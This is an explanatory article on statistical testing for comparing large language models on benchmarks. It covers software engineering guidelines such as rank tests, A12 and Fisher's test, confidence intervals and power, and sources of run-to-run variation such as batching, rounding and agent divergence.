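# Statistical tests for comparing AI models: software engineering guidelines applied to large language models

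## What is measured when two models are compared

Developers compare large language models mostly by benchmark, a fixed collection of problems, often a few hundred, that every model attempts. The HumanEval benchmark, for example, consists of 164 short Python programming tasks, each with tests that the model's code must pass. The result is usually the percentage of problems each model solves. A model's output is normally partly random, so its score can change from one run to the next, and some of the gap between two models may be due to chance.

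Software engineering researchers met a version of this problem earlier, when they compared techniques that rely on chance, such as randomised search algorithms. Their standing advice is to run each technique many times, apply a test based on ranks, and report the size of the difference on a standardised scale. Whether the same advice supports a claim about language models depends on what the repetitions actually repeat. A small invented example has most of the difficulties in it already:

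| Problem | A, run 1 | A, run 2 | A, run 3 | A, run 4 | B, run 1 | B, run 2 | B, run 3 | B, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |

A problem is one test item, here a coding task. An attempt is one model's answer to one problem, recorded in one cell as 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A run is one model's attempts at every problem in the benchmark, one attempt per problem. Each run fills a column, and its score is the share of 1s. Over four runs, model A averages 55% and model B 40%, but someone who saw only run 3 would have reported B ahead by 20 points.

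In the table, both models always pass problem 1 and always fail problem 5, and they do equally well on problem 4, so the whole 15-point gap comes from problems 2 and 3. Results vary between attempts at the same problem (within-problem variance), and a model's chance of success varies from problem to problem (between-problem variance).

### The basic statistical terms

Five problems are too few for useful statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) has a fictional example of more realistic size, in which two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, score 83.6% and 86.7% on HumanEval.

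The effect size is the size of the difference, here 3.1 percentage points. The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, usually that the true difference is 0 points. To compare the two, an analyst needs the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance. Miller gives a standard error of 2.1 points for this difference, using a paired comparison (an analysis of the differences problem by problem). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon. The 95% describes the procedure because, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, about 95% of intervals from many valid studies would contain the true value, while any single interval either contains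 it or does not.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if that hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. A 3.1-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.14. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

Statistical power is the probability, before a study is run, that the test will reach significance if a difference of a stated size is real. With a standard error of 2.1 points, a true 3-point difference would reach significance only about 30% of the time, so a null result on HumanEval would be weak evidence for any conclusion. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 problems, even if scores did not vary between attempts. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even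 with 80% power, two independent studies will both reach significance at most 64% of the time.

The p-value of 0.14 is calculated by assuming that chance alone produced the gap, so it cannot be the probability that this assumption is true, or that the two models are equally good. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the models are equal, since the interval in Miller's example still includes a 7-point lead. A tiny p-value need not mean a large difference, because with enough problems even a trivial difference becomes significant. Greenland and colleagues warn that a small p-value counts against all of the test's assumptions together, so the cause may be a real difference, attempts that were not independent, or an analyst who reported only the most flattering of several comparisons.

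Even people with long statistical training make these misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found them in every group. In one of the studies, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

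When two models are compared, the confidence interval that matters is the one around the difference between their scores. It can exclude zero even when the models' separate intervals overlap. In Miller's fictional example, Galleon scores 65.5% and Dreadnought 63.0% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their intervals overlap (64.1 to 66.9 and 61.6 to 64.4), but the interval for the difference is 1.2 to 3.8 points, wholly above zero. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, is therefore too strict when it treats overlapping intervals around neighbouring models as marking the comparisons that a leaderboard cannot support.

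### These problems, or problems like them

All of these quantities refer to a "true" difference, which can be defined in two ways. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the first with a driving theory test that has a published question list. A candidate who learns the list has done what the test requires, regardless of how they would do on other questions. For a language model, the corresponding quantity is the fixed-benchmark target, which is its expected score on exactly the problems in the benchmark.

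Most benchmarks are used to estimate how well a model would do on problems outside the benchmark. Hardly anyone needs the particular 164 functions in HumanEval; people read the score as evidence about code that nobody has written yet. The new-problem target is the model's expected score on the wider population of problems that the benchmark represents. Miller formalizes this by supposing that the questions are random draws from an unseen "super-population", which the paper itself describes as hypothetical. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on the benchmark's own problems, from generalized accuracy, on the wider population.

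Wang gives an example in which two models answer 100 true/false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. B is better on those 100 questions, and no test is needed to show it. But the result is almost no evidence about which model would do better on other questions. If A has a 50% chance of being right on a newly drawn question, its total out of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a gap of two could easily be due to chance. Rerunning the models on the same questions would not help, because the scores would be 50 and 52 every time.

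In practice, uncertainty is wider for the new-problem target because it includes the selection of problems as well as variation in answers. NIST's *New Report*, which announces work by Keller and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The right target depends on the question. The fixed list is appropriate when, for example, the question is whether a model can solve one specific open problem in mathematics. It is a mistake to compute uncertainty for the fixed list and then draw a conclusion about coding ability.

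### Where chance enters

A score could have come out differently for several reasons. In the order in which they arise:

1. Training. A model starts from random numbers and usually takes its training data in a shuffled order, and a different random seed gives a different model. *Physics of Language Models (2025)* reports large differences in benchmark accuracy over eight seeds, for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). Much of the variation remained when the data order stayed the same and only the starting numbers changed.

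2. Sampling of answers. A model computes probabilities for the next token and draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Depending on which run they picked, a score moved by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Attempts diverged early, often within the first few percent of tokens, and small differences grew into different ways of solving the problem.

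3. Serving and environment. In the same experiments, standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness. Earlier work summarised in *Dating the Model (2026)* traces such variation to rounding errors that depend on batch size (how many requests a machine handles together), numerical precision and hardware. That paper adds a less obvious source, the current date, which can enter the hidden instructions in front of a user's question and so changes from day to day.

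4. Choice of problems. A coding benchmark of 200 items is one draw from the space of coding problems, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter puts it, and another draw would rank models somewhat differently.

5. Choice of prompt and scorer. The same question in a multiple-choice and an open-ended format can produce different rankings, and where people or other models grade the answers, the graders disagree.

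Rerunning a trained model varies the sampling of answers and anything in the serving and environment that changes between runs. Those conditions presumably change less over four runs in one afternoon than over four runs spread across a month. The training, problems, prompt and scorer stay the same. Wang makes the same point about training curves, which plot a model's score as training proceeds. Every point on a curve uses the same questions, so even two smooth, well-separated curves don't show how much the gap between them depends on which questions were chosen.

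More repetition therefore reduces only some of the error. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking (2026)*, error from problems, prompt wordings and repeated attempts shrinks as an evaluator includes more of each. The temperature and the scoring method are fixed choices, so the error they contribute stays the same size however many attempts are averaged. It can shrink only if the evaluator repeats the study with other choices.

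### Three claims that need different evidence

"Model A scores higher than model B on this benchmark" is a claim about the fixed-benchmark target. Repeated runs are the right evidence for it if both models are tested with the same prompt and scorer. In the table at the start, enough runs would show whether A is better than B on problems 2 and 3.

Supporting the claim that "model A is better at this kind of task" requires new problems, or at least an analysis that treats the existing ones as a sample, because more runs of the same five problems cannot show whether problems like 2 and 3 are common. The claim is also ambiguous about what "model A" refers to, because many evaluations now place the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds back their results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how dependable the rankings on such leaderboards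 are, using a coefficient that runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all lasting differences). The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark, for the underlying models ranked independently of scaffold. The same data can therefore be good evidence for choosing a finished product but poor evidence about the model inside it.

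The claim "This training method produces better models" is even harder to support, because each trained model is a single observation of the method. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an artifact, such as a trained model, and the procedure that made it. They trained BERT, an earlier language model, 25 times with different random seeds so that other researchers could test whether a finding held for the procedure or only for the one copy in common use. They propose resampling both the seeds and the test examples, since either could have been different.

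*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes a small Greek company's attempt to improve a model's accuracy in Greek. The company spent several weeks building new training corpora before it checked how much the score varied with the training seed. Three training runs of one configuration, differing only in the seed, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was wider than every difference the company had been interpreting. The usual error bar for its 1,000 test items was ±3.4 points, but that covered only the choice of items. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, and the low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation, because on the logic questions that model had shifted from answering "true" to answering "unknown". Taking the spread at face value, the company calculated that 90% power would require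 about 11 training runs per method to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, neither of which it could afford.

*Signal and Noise (2025)* defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores over several training runs. It considers this too expensive to estimate for the largest models, so it uses the variation among the last checkpoints (saved copies) of a single training run instead. These checkpoints all come from the same seed, so their variation cannot directly show how a second training run would have turned out.

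## The tests that software engineering guidelines prescribe

Software engineering's standing advice on statistical tests grew out of work on randomised algorithms, programs that make some choices at random. The simplest example is random testing, where a tool feeds random inputs to a program until one triggers a failure. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, imagine three such runs on the same program, which need 24, 2 and 274 inputs. The mean of 100 describes none of these runs well.

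Search algorithms, which researchers use to generate tests or repair bugs, have the same problem. A genetic algorithm, for example, starts from random candidate solutions and keeps altering and recombining the best ones, so a lucky start can make a mediocre algorithm look good.

### How researchers handled chance in 2009

Arcuri and Briand reviewed 107 full-length papers from 2009, drawn from a leading journal, a leading conference and a small symposium on search algorithms. Sixteen of the papers used randomised algorithms. About half of these relied on a single run, and only six used at least 30 runs. Only five used any statistical test, and none reported a standardised effect size.

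Running an algorithm many times did not guarantee a sound comparison. One of the 16, a prize-winning paper on automatic bug fixing, ran its genetic algorithm 100 times per program but never compared it with random search. The algorithm began each run with 40 random candidates, and in half of the case study it needed an average of 41 evaluations or fewer to find a patch. In those cases it typically found the patch before any evolution had begun, so random search would probably have done about as well.

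Sixteen papers are a small sample, and nine of them came from the specialised symposium. In 2014 Arcuri and Briand published an extended version, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Tests for Assessing Randomized Algorithms in Software Engineering*, which added papers from 2010 to the review and focused on software testing. Its core advice was still to use rank tests, effect sizes and a minimum number of runs.

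### The procedure for one problem instance

The 2011 procedure applies to one problem instance at a time, such as one program that needs tests:

1. Run each algorithm at least 1,000 times on that instance. Researchers who cannot do this should explain why and report how long the whole study took. If 30 runs took an hour in total, there is little excuse for stopping there.
2. For graded results, such as the share of code that the tests cover, apply the Mann-Whitney U-test. For pass-or-fail results, apply Fisher's exact test.
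3. Report every p-value, whether or not it is below 0.05.
4. Report a standardised effect size, with a confidence interval if possible. This is A12 for graded results and the odds ratio for pass-or-fail results.
5. Report means and standard deviations, or the raw counts of successes, so that other researchers can combine the results with their own.

To compare more than two algorithms, researchers test each pair. Arcuri and Briand advise against the Bonferroni adjustment, a common correction for running several tests, and prefer that researchers publish all the p-values and let readers adjust them.

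Pass-or-fail results often depend on a time limit. If an algorithm has an hour to find a patch, a failed run shows only that it needed more than an hour. The procedure is therefore to compare success rates first. If these are similar, the researcher can compare the times of the successful runs, or recount the successes at half the time limit, which needs no new runs.

Fisher's exact test takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often chance would split them at least as unevenly between two algorithms. Suppose algorithm A succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on one program and B in 5 of 10. If the 13 successes fell at random among the 20 runs, the probability of a split of 8 to 5 or wider, in either direction, would be about 0.35, which is the p-value. With the same success rates over 100 runs each, the p-value would be far below 0.001.

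The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, which is 4 for A and 1 for B, so the odds ratio is 4. If an algorithm never fails, its odds are undefined because the divisor is zero. Arcuri and Briand therefore add a small constant, such as 0.5, to every count, which lowers the ratio in this example to 3.4.

### Why they prefer ranks to means

The familiar alternative to the U-test is the t-test, which compares means. With small samples, it relies on the data being roughly normal, and the results of random testing are far from normal. If each input has a 1% chance of triggering a failure, the mean number of inputs needed to trigger one is 100, but the most likely number is 1.

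Larger samples help, because averages of many results tend towards a normal distribution even when the individual results are not normally distributed. A common rule of thumb is that 30 observations are enough. Arcuri and Briand object that this rule comes from behavioural science and that they know of no evidence for it in randomised algorithms. They also note that the running time of an algorithm with no time limit may not have a finite mean, although the observed runs will always have an average.

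The U-test pools the results of both algorithms, ranks them from lowest to highest, and checks whether one algorithm's ranks are higher than chance would explain. The t-test makes a different comparison, and the two tests can favour opposite techniques. In Arcuri and Briand's example, random testing needs µ inputs on average to find a failure. A new technique, A, needs 0.85µ on average, and its results are normally distributed.

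A has the better mean, but half of the random-testing runs finish within about 0.7µ inputs, while half of A's runs take more than 0.85µ. A minority of very long runs raises random testing's mean. Random testing can therefore beat A in most pairings of individual runs despite its worse mean. According to the paper, with a million runs of each, a t-test would favour A and a U-test would favour random testing.

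The paper's example needs a smaller variance for A to make the two tests conflict. It gives A the same variance as random testing, so A wins about 51% of the pairings and both tests favour it. With that variance, A would also need a negative number of inputs about a fifth of the time. If A's standard deviation is only 0.2µ, random testing wins about 56% of the pairings and the tests conflict.

The right test then depends on the user's goal. A team that wants to minimize the total number of inputs over hundreds of runs should compare means and choose A. In a single run, random testing is more likely to finish first. This conflict cannot arise with single pass-or-fail attempts, because the technique with the higher success rate also wins more pairings.

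At 1,000 runs, Arcuri and Briand see no practical difference in power between the tests. They choose the U-test mainly for its effect size. The usual effect size for means divides their difference by the standard deviation, which is hard to interpret when the data are very skewed.

The guidelines recommend a standardised measure because raw differences are hard to compare across programs. On one program, A might need 100 inputs and B only 1, a difference of 99. On another, A might need 100,000 and B 200,000. The second difference is about a thousand times larger, even though B needs only twice as many inputs as A there, while A needs 100 times as many as B on the first program.

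### Working out A12 by hand

A12 is the chance that a random result of A beats a random result of B, with ties counted half. Suppose three runs of A score 62, 64 and 65, and three runs of B score 60, 61 and 63. In order, they are:

| Score | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | B | B | A | B | A | A |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The formula that Arcuri and Briand give is

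A12 = (R₁/m − (m + 1)/2) / n

where R₁ is the sum of A's ranks, m is the number of A's results and n is the number of B's. Here R₁ = 3 + 5 + 6 = 14, so A12 = (14/3 − 2)/3 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

Counting the pairings that A wins gives the same answer. The 62 is higher than two of B's three scores, and the 64 and 65 are each higher than all three, so A wins 8 of 9 pairings. The formula works because A's ranks would be 1, 2 and 3 if A lost every pairing, and each win adds one to their sum. Tied results each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so a tie between A and B adds half to the sum.

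An A12 of 0.89 estimates that a run of A beats a run of B 89% of the time. This is not the probability that A is the better technique, and an estimate from six runs is very uncertain. An exact U-test on these scores gives a p-value of 0.20. With three runs each, the p-value cannot fall below 0.10, even if every A score is higher than every B score.

For this reason Arcuri and Briand want a confidence interval around A12. If the estimate is 0.54 and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.59, for example, the interval includes 0.5, so the two techniques may be equally good. However, they mistakenly say that the true value lies inside the interval with 95% probability, a misreading that Greenland and colleagues correct.

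### The argument that a practitioner must choose anyway

With enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so Arcuri and Briand give the p-value little weight in practice and rely on the effect size and its confidence interval.

Arcuri and Briand also argue from the practitioner's position. Suppose a company is choosing between two software testing techniques, A and B. A did better in the experiment, but the p-value is 0.06. By the usual convention a researcher would report no difference, but the company still has to use one of the two, and tossing a coin would ignore the evidence. Arcuri and Briand say that if the costs are similar, the company should pick the technique that performed better, whatever the p-value. If the costs differ, it should weigh the likely benefit against them.

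This is a good argument for someone who has to decide now and would lose about as much from either mistake. It is weaker for a team that already uses B, because switching takes effort and there may be no improvement.

It also does not justify a published claim that A is better. A researcher, unlike the company, can conclude that the data are inconclusive, and readers will apply the claim to programs outside the experiment. The same difference exists between a developer who needs a language model by Friday and a laboratory that announces a new leader on a benchmark.

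### Robust and Bayesian alternatives

Later statistical advice in the field is more cautious about rank tests. In simulations, unequal variances distort the usual large-sample version of the U-test, even when both samples are the same size, and it can perform worse than the t-test. Results also vary by software. Eleven statistical packages produced p-values on both sides of 0.05 from the same data, because some used an exact calculation and others an approximation, and because they handled ties differently. Ties are common on a benchmark of a few hundred problems, because a run can produce only a limited number of different scores.

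The t-test also has problems with skewed data. In one simulation with 160 observations, its false alarm rate was 13% instead of the intended 10%.

One remedy is the trimmed mean, which typically discards the lowest 20% and highest 20% of results and averages the rest. In a set of 63 software projects, 62% had productivity below the mean because a few very productive projects had raised it, but only 54% fell below the trimmed mean. Yuen's test compares two trimmed means and allows the two groups to have different variances.

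Trimming makes sense for running times or costs, where a few extreme values can dominate, but it is a bad idea for single pass-or-fail attempts. If a model passes 85 of 100 attempts, trimming removes all 15 failures and 25 of the passes, so the trimmed mean is 100%. Cliff's delta, which equals 2 × A12 − 1, is safer there because it handles ties, and it has its own standard error.

Furia, Feldt and Torkar (2018) object to significance testing itself in *Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research*. They argue that researchers want the probability of a hypothesis given the data, while a p-value gives only the probability of such data if the hypothesis is true.

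The two can differ greatly, as their example of a program checker shows. Suppose only 1% of programs are free of a certain error, and the checker correctly classifies 99% of good programs and 99% of faulty ones. Out of 10,000 programs, it correctly passes 99 of the 100 good ones and wrongly passes 99 of the 9,900 faulty ones. A program that passes is therefore only 50% likely to be good.

Bayesian analysis calculates the probability that researchers want, which is how probable each possible value of a quantity is given the observed data. It starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value was before the experiment. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each value, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

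In the earlier example, A succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and B in 5 of 10. If every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible at the start, independently for each algorithm, the probability that A has the higher success rate is about 91%. Fisher's test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.35. The two figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. The 91% is closer to what a practitioner choosing between the algorithms needs, but it depends on the prior. An analyst who had good reason to expect two nearly identical algorithms would get a figure nearer 50%.

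Furia and colleagues used Bayesian methods to reanalyse two published studies. One, which Furia had co-written, compared the speed of programming languages, and its original tests had given inconclusive or counterintuitive results for some pairs. The Bayesian reanalysis estimated how much faster one language was than another and where more data would help. The researchers concede that conventional methods, properly applied, can lead to similar conclusions, but they argue that these methods are harder to interpret and easier to misuse.

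Few software engineering researchers had adopted Bayesian statistics by then. Furia and colleagues found that of 24 empirical papers from the leading software engineering conference between 2013 and 2018, six used significance tests, five reported effect sizes, and none used Bayesian statistics.

### How the advice reached language models

Single runs are still common in studies of language models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 572 code benchmarks, 64% of which reported results from a single pass, with no control for randomness.

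Twenty-two researchers wrote the guidelines and revised them in 2026. The guidelines recommend repeating experiments and describing the spread of the results as well as the average. To compare models or tools, they recommend a statistical test together with an effect size. Their examples of suitable methods are the Mann-Whitney U-test, McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail results, and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times.

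Baltes and colleagues drop the figure of 1,000 runs and set no fixed number, because the right number depends on how variable the task is and how precise the answer has to be. Researchers should justify their choice with a power calculation, or by adding runs until the averages and other summary figures stabilize. A small pilot study can show how much variation to expect.

All of this is advice that researchers "should" follow, whereas the guidelines reserve "must" for firm requirements. For example, researchers "must" explain why a benchmark and a metric suit the study, and their use in earlier papers is not enough justification. A study could therefore meet every firm requirement on benchmarks and metrics and still report only one run per model. Baltes and colleagues make an important addition to the older advice by asking researchers to justify how a benchmark's problems were chosen and,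 if they were chosen for convenience, to discuss what that means for conclusions about other problems.

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, turns the advice into a fixed protocol with its own software, and names Arcuri and Briand's 2014 guide as a model. The protocol distinguishes a system's quality (its expected performance), its stability (how much the results vary between runs), and estimation uncertainty (how precisely the experiment has measured them). More runs narrow the confidence interval but do not make the system more stable.

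A hypothetical example in the paper shows why a single figure can mislead. Model A solves 65.8% of the problems in its first run but averages 32.8% over 100 runs. Models B and C have similar averages, 52.9% and 54.0%, but their standard deviations are 17.5 and 34 points. C also scores higher than B on pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Unreliable models can score high on this measure. For example, a model that passed 5 of 10 attempts at a problem would have an estimated pass@5 of 99.6% on it.

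Ortin replaces a fixed number of runs with adaptive sampling. The researcher sets a minimum number of runs, a maximum width for the confidence interval and a budget in tokens. After the minimum, the software adds one run at a time until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. For pass-or-fail attempts at one task, an interval 10 percentage points wide takes about 380 attempts if the model passes half the time, but a little over 80 if it passes 95% of the time.

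If sampling stops once the interval is narrow, the textbook interval for a proportion could end it after five lucky passes, because that interval has zero width when every attempt has passed. Ortin instead uses the Wilson interval, which still runs from about 57% to 100% after five passes out of five. Stopping as soon as an interval looks narrow can still favour intervals that are too narrow, so Ortin advises researchers to report and assess the stopping rule together with the interval's reliability.

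For comparisons, the default methods depend on whether the observations come in natural pairs:

| Observations | Test | Interval for the difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Mann-Whitney U | Bootstrap | Cliff's delta |
| Paired | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Bootstrap that redraws whole pairs | Matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation |

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks that favour A with those that favour B. The rank-biserial correlation measures the balance between them on a scale from −1 to 1. Ortin allows other methods if the researcher justifies them and says paired pass-or-fail results need a test suited to such data. The paper gives the conventional thresholds for small, medium and large effects, but only as rough guides.

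The choice of row can change the result considerably. In the invented benchmark of five problems, where A averaged 55% and B 40%, treating the four runs of each model as independent observations gives an A12 of 0.78 and a Cliff's delta of 0.56. Pairing the two models' pass rates by problem instead gives a rank-biserial correlation of 1, the largest possible value, because this measure normally leaves out ties and A did better on the only two problems where the models differed.

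In a demonstration on HumanEval, Ortin treats each complete run as an independent observation. Ortin notes that the confidence intervals for each model's average concern repeated runs of the same 164 problems. They are therefore intervals for the fixed-benchmark target.

The reporting standard covers what a reader needs to check or repeat such a study. Besides the results and their intervals, Ortin wants researchers to report the number of runs and the stopping rule, the exact model version and settings, the prompts, the date and time, the versions of the benchmark and its tests, and the number of tokens used. The date matters because a provider can change a model, or the system that serves it, without changing the model's name.

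### The premise of independent runs

The U-test and Fisher's test assume that runs are independent, meaning that for a given technique and problem, the result of one run gives no information about the next. Arcuri and Briand call independence "usually trivial to achieve", since the researcher only has to give the random number generator a new seed for each run.

They are right for a search algorithm. All of its randomness normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, a routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Different seeds give sequences that are unrelated for practical purposes. The algorithm starts each run from scratch, and the researcher keeps the code and the problem the same. A thousand seeds therefore give a thousand independent draws from one fixed distribution, and anyone can replay a run by reusing its seed.

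Even runs on the same problem instance may not be independent. If runs stop at a time limit, for instance, a busy computer may spoil a whole batch. Independence also holds only within one problem instance, so a thousand runs on one program provide very little information about another.

Ortin applies the premise to language models by treating each run as an independent draw from the model's random process. But in the HumanEval demonstration, no seed was available for either model, and one ran on its provider's servers, where the researcher could not hold conditions constant.

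## Whether repeated runs of a large model are independent

Setting a seed makes a search algorithm repeatable because the random number generator is normally the only part of it that varies. In a language model, a seed controls only the random sampling of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from variation caused by rounding and by the serving system. Because of that variation, identical requests can get different answers even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token instead of sampling.

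The U-test and Fisher's test work even when results vary between runs, and require only that the runs be independent. Judging whether runs of a large model are independent requires knowing where the variation comes from.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix the answer

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 and get 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Real computers keep more digits but still round. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it first subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

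A language model computes the probabilities for each token by adding up a vast number of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many cores. The programs that a model normally uses to produce answers add numbers in an order that does not depend on which core finishes first, so a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets results that are identical to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes a common explanation for varying answers, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and this changes the order of the sums. It quotes a description of this mechanism from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

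According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the programs divide sums differently for small batches than for large ones, so the same request is rounded slightly differently at quiet and busy times. Rounding can also change with how the server splits a long prompt, or with how much stored work it can reuse. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't control what others send.

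Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, after the same preceding text, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word, and all the text that followed depended on that word.

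Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the programs that did the model's calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

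Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems differed between setups. With the more precise 32-bit format, 2.2% did.

The effect on scores depended heavily on the benchmark. For the same reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation across the 12 setups was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition set, but only 1.04 points on the 500 problems. AIME'24 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems.

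Both groups offer a remedy, but using either one requires control of the server, which customers of a commercial provider do not have. Full 32-bit arithmetic takes twice the memory and time of BF16, and Yuan and colleagues' hybrid version uses about a third less memory than full 32-bit. Thinking Machines Lab's programs took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

### What happens when the model uses tools

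Small differences between runs can grow more when the model works as an agent. An agent reads files, runs commands and reacts to the output, so one changed word can lead to a different command, whose output changes what the agent does next. The tools can also add variation, for example when a command takes longer on a busy machine and hits a time limit.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by one agent at the same repair in Django, a web framework, both at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were the same. In one attempt, the agent then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it wrote "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

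This comes from the largest experiment on the subject. The researchers used all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They combined each model with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and with two temperatures, 0 and the one the model's developers recommend. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

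The standard deviation of the run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs, 2.2 to 6.0 points, is a less useful measure because, unlike the standard deviation, it tends to widen as researchers add runs. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. A developer who ran an old and a new version once each could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement.

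Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. For all six pairs of model and scaffold, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least as large as at the recommended temperature. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores noisier, but there is no sign that it reduces the noise, as evaluators expect. Temperature 0 also changed what the experiment measured. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

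Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between attempts. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, two attempts at the same problem typically diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Both points are very early, since attempts run to thousands of tokens. Across the models, attempts diverged within the first 1% of their length.

### Random runs can still be dependent

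Suppose an evaluator tosses the same coin ten times a day. The tosses are random and independent. If someone swaps in a biased coin on some days, the tosses are still random, but those made on the same day share a coin. Ten tosses on one day then give less information about the long-run average than one toss on each of ten days.

Repeated runs of a language model can share conditions in the same way:

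- A cache may return a stored answer to a repeated request, so that the second attempt is only a copy of the first.
- A busy server may slow every request for an hour, and attempts that exceed a rate limit or a time limit then count as failures.
- A provider may update the model between two sets of runs without announcing it.
- An agent may leave files or installed packages behind in an environment that the next attempt also uses.

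Wrongly treating runs as independent can make the calculated standard error much too small. Suppose sampling makes run scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and server conditions shift all of a day's runs up or down together with a standard deviation of 1 point. An evaluator who makes ten runs in one day would calculate a standard error of 1.4/√10, or 0.44 points. The true figure is 1.09 points, because averaging the runs does not reduce the shift they share. Ten runs on ten different days would have a standard error of 0.54 points.

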